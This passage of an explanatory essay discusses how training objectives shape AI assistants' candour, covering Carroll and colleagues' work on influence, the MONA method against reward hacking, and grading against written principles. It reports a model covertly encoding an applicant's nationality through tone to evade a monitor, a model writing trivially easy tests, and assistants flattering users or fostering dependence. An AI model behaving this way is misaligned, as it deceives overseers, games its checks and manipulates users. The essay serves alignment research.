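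Changing how far ahead outcomes count in training does not solve the problem either. A longer horizon can reveal the harm done by clickbait, which attracts attention at first but erodes users' trust in a website. Flattery may work in the same way. But a longer horizon also gives a system time to influence users in slow ways that would not increase its reward over a shorter one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each could either encourage undesirable influence or make the assistant too cautious to be useful.

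One of their own proposals is helpful for thinking about candour. An assistant may influence someone only if, under every set of preferences the person could come to hold, they would rate its overall behaviour at least as highly as having no assistant. A chatbot that gives the algebra student hints would probably meet this condition. The student would rather have a hint than nothing today, and in the Turkish trial the students who got hints did about as well in the exam as those without a chatbot. A chatbot that supplies solutions would fail, because a student who has just done badly in the exam would rather have had no chatbot.

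Telling the founder about the $30 loss would probably also pass, since both a cautious and an ambitious founder can use that fact. Telling the patient the prognosis is harder to justify, because the patient could become someone who would rather not have known, and one such possibility is enough for the rule to forbid the answer. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in some situations the rule permits only inaction, which for an assistant would often mean deflecting.

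### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

Some safety researchers argue that training should be deliberately short-sighted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward through behaviour its developers wouldn't want. It distinguishes single-step hacks, such as a flattering answer, from plans in which an early step sets up a later reward. Such plans are harder for people to spot, and training on distant results encourages them.

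MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA replaces the rewards that follow with a judge's estimate of how useful the action will be:

ordinary training: reward now + later rewards actually received

MONA: reward now + later benefit predicted by the judge

In one experiment, a Gemini model first summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality covertly through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this.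 With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it did about as well as possible without that information.

In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on independent tests.

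Farquhar and colleagues then tried an approval signal based on results. A separate, unchanging copy of the decision-maker read each loan summary, and its decision determined the score. The model again learned to hide the nationality in its tone. They cite this as an example of how hindsight feedback, including that of Liang and colleagues, can go wrong. They rank a judge's own predictions among the safest sources of approval, simulated results as less safe and real results as the least safe.

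The argument for MONA and the case for judging advice by its later results concern different kinds of short-sightedness, so they need not conflict. Rater myopia is a rater's failure to consider the later effects of advice. MONA limits how far ahead the training itself optimizes, and it relies on a rater who does consider the future. Standard RLHF already scores one answer at a time, so a developer could keep that limit and replace the myopic rater with a far-sighted one.

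The table uses invented numbers to show what each approach would reward. The third answer encourages the founder to bring every decision back to the assistant, which leads to high ratings for months without improving the business.

| Answer to the founder | Value now | Later ratings | Later benefit the judge predicts | Total with later ratings | Total with MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | −2 | +5 | +5 | 3 | 3 |
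| Flattering | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds dependence | 0 | +6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Training on later ratings would favour dependence, whereas MONA would favour candour, because the judge sees no reason to expect dependence to help. This holds even if the judge doesn't recognise dependence as harmful. MONA also addresses part of the objection by Carroll and colleagues, since an assistant is rewarded for slowly changing the founder only if the judge approves of each step.

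Under MONA, an assistant won't learn to give unusual advice if the judge can't see why it would work. MONA also doesn't solve the problem of mistaken forecasts. An assistant can still be rewarded for persuading the judge that a bad answer will turn out well, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't fix sycophancy in single answers. They don't recommend it for today's systems either, because they designed it for far more capable ones whose plans people may not understand.

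The two methods could still complement each other. RLHS works because its simulator doesn't rely on the chatbot's claims. A judge could do the same by forecasting the result from the founder's figures before seeing any of the answers. The judge would then already know about the $30 loss when reading the praise. The forecast would be independent of the answer, and the assistant wouldn't be rewarded for what the founder later does or feels. None of the studies described here tested this combination on unwelcome advice.

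The danger that concerns Farquhar and colleagues is smaller than the one Liang and colleagues measured, as long as developers don't train assistants over months of conversation with the same person. An assistant with a long memory and a reward for lasting satisfaction would have much more opportunity to shape its users.

### Grading against written principles

Of the methods developers already use, grading answers against written principles comes closest to a far-sighted judge. Farquhar and colleagues list a variant of Constitutional AI, in which a model checks each step for good reasoning or practical sense, as one way to produce approval. This grading needs no follow-up survey, and the developer can tell the grader to weigh long-term benefit. Anthropic used such grading in training Claude Opus 4.7, which was less sycophantic than its predecessor, though other changes may have contributed.

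The wording of the principles has to settle the question of paternalism. Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies on what a person "would endorse on reflection". OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, which include honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the Model Spec treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value.

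These standards could lead to different answers for the algebra student. A grader that relies on the instruction would accept a full solution, because the student asked for one. A grader that considers what the student would think after the exam might prefer a hint. The first standard risks giving people help they will regret asking for, and the second risks overruling them based on a guess. An assistant could often avoid the choice by asking whether the student wants to learn the method or just needs the answer.

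Principles also can't supply missing facts. A grader told to reward advice "for the founder's long-term benefit" must still work out that the founder's business plan loses money on every customer and that encouragement won't change this. Before using a grader for training, developers could test its forecasts by having it score old conversations whose results they already know, such as tutoring sessions followed by an exam. If it gives higher scores to the sessions after which students failed, it needs better principles or better forecasts.
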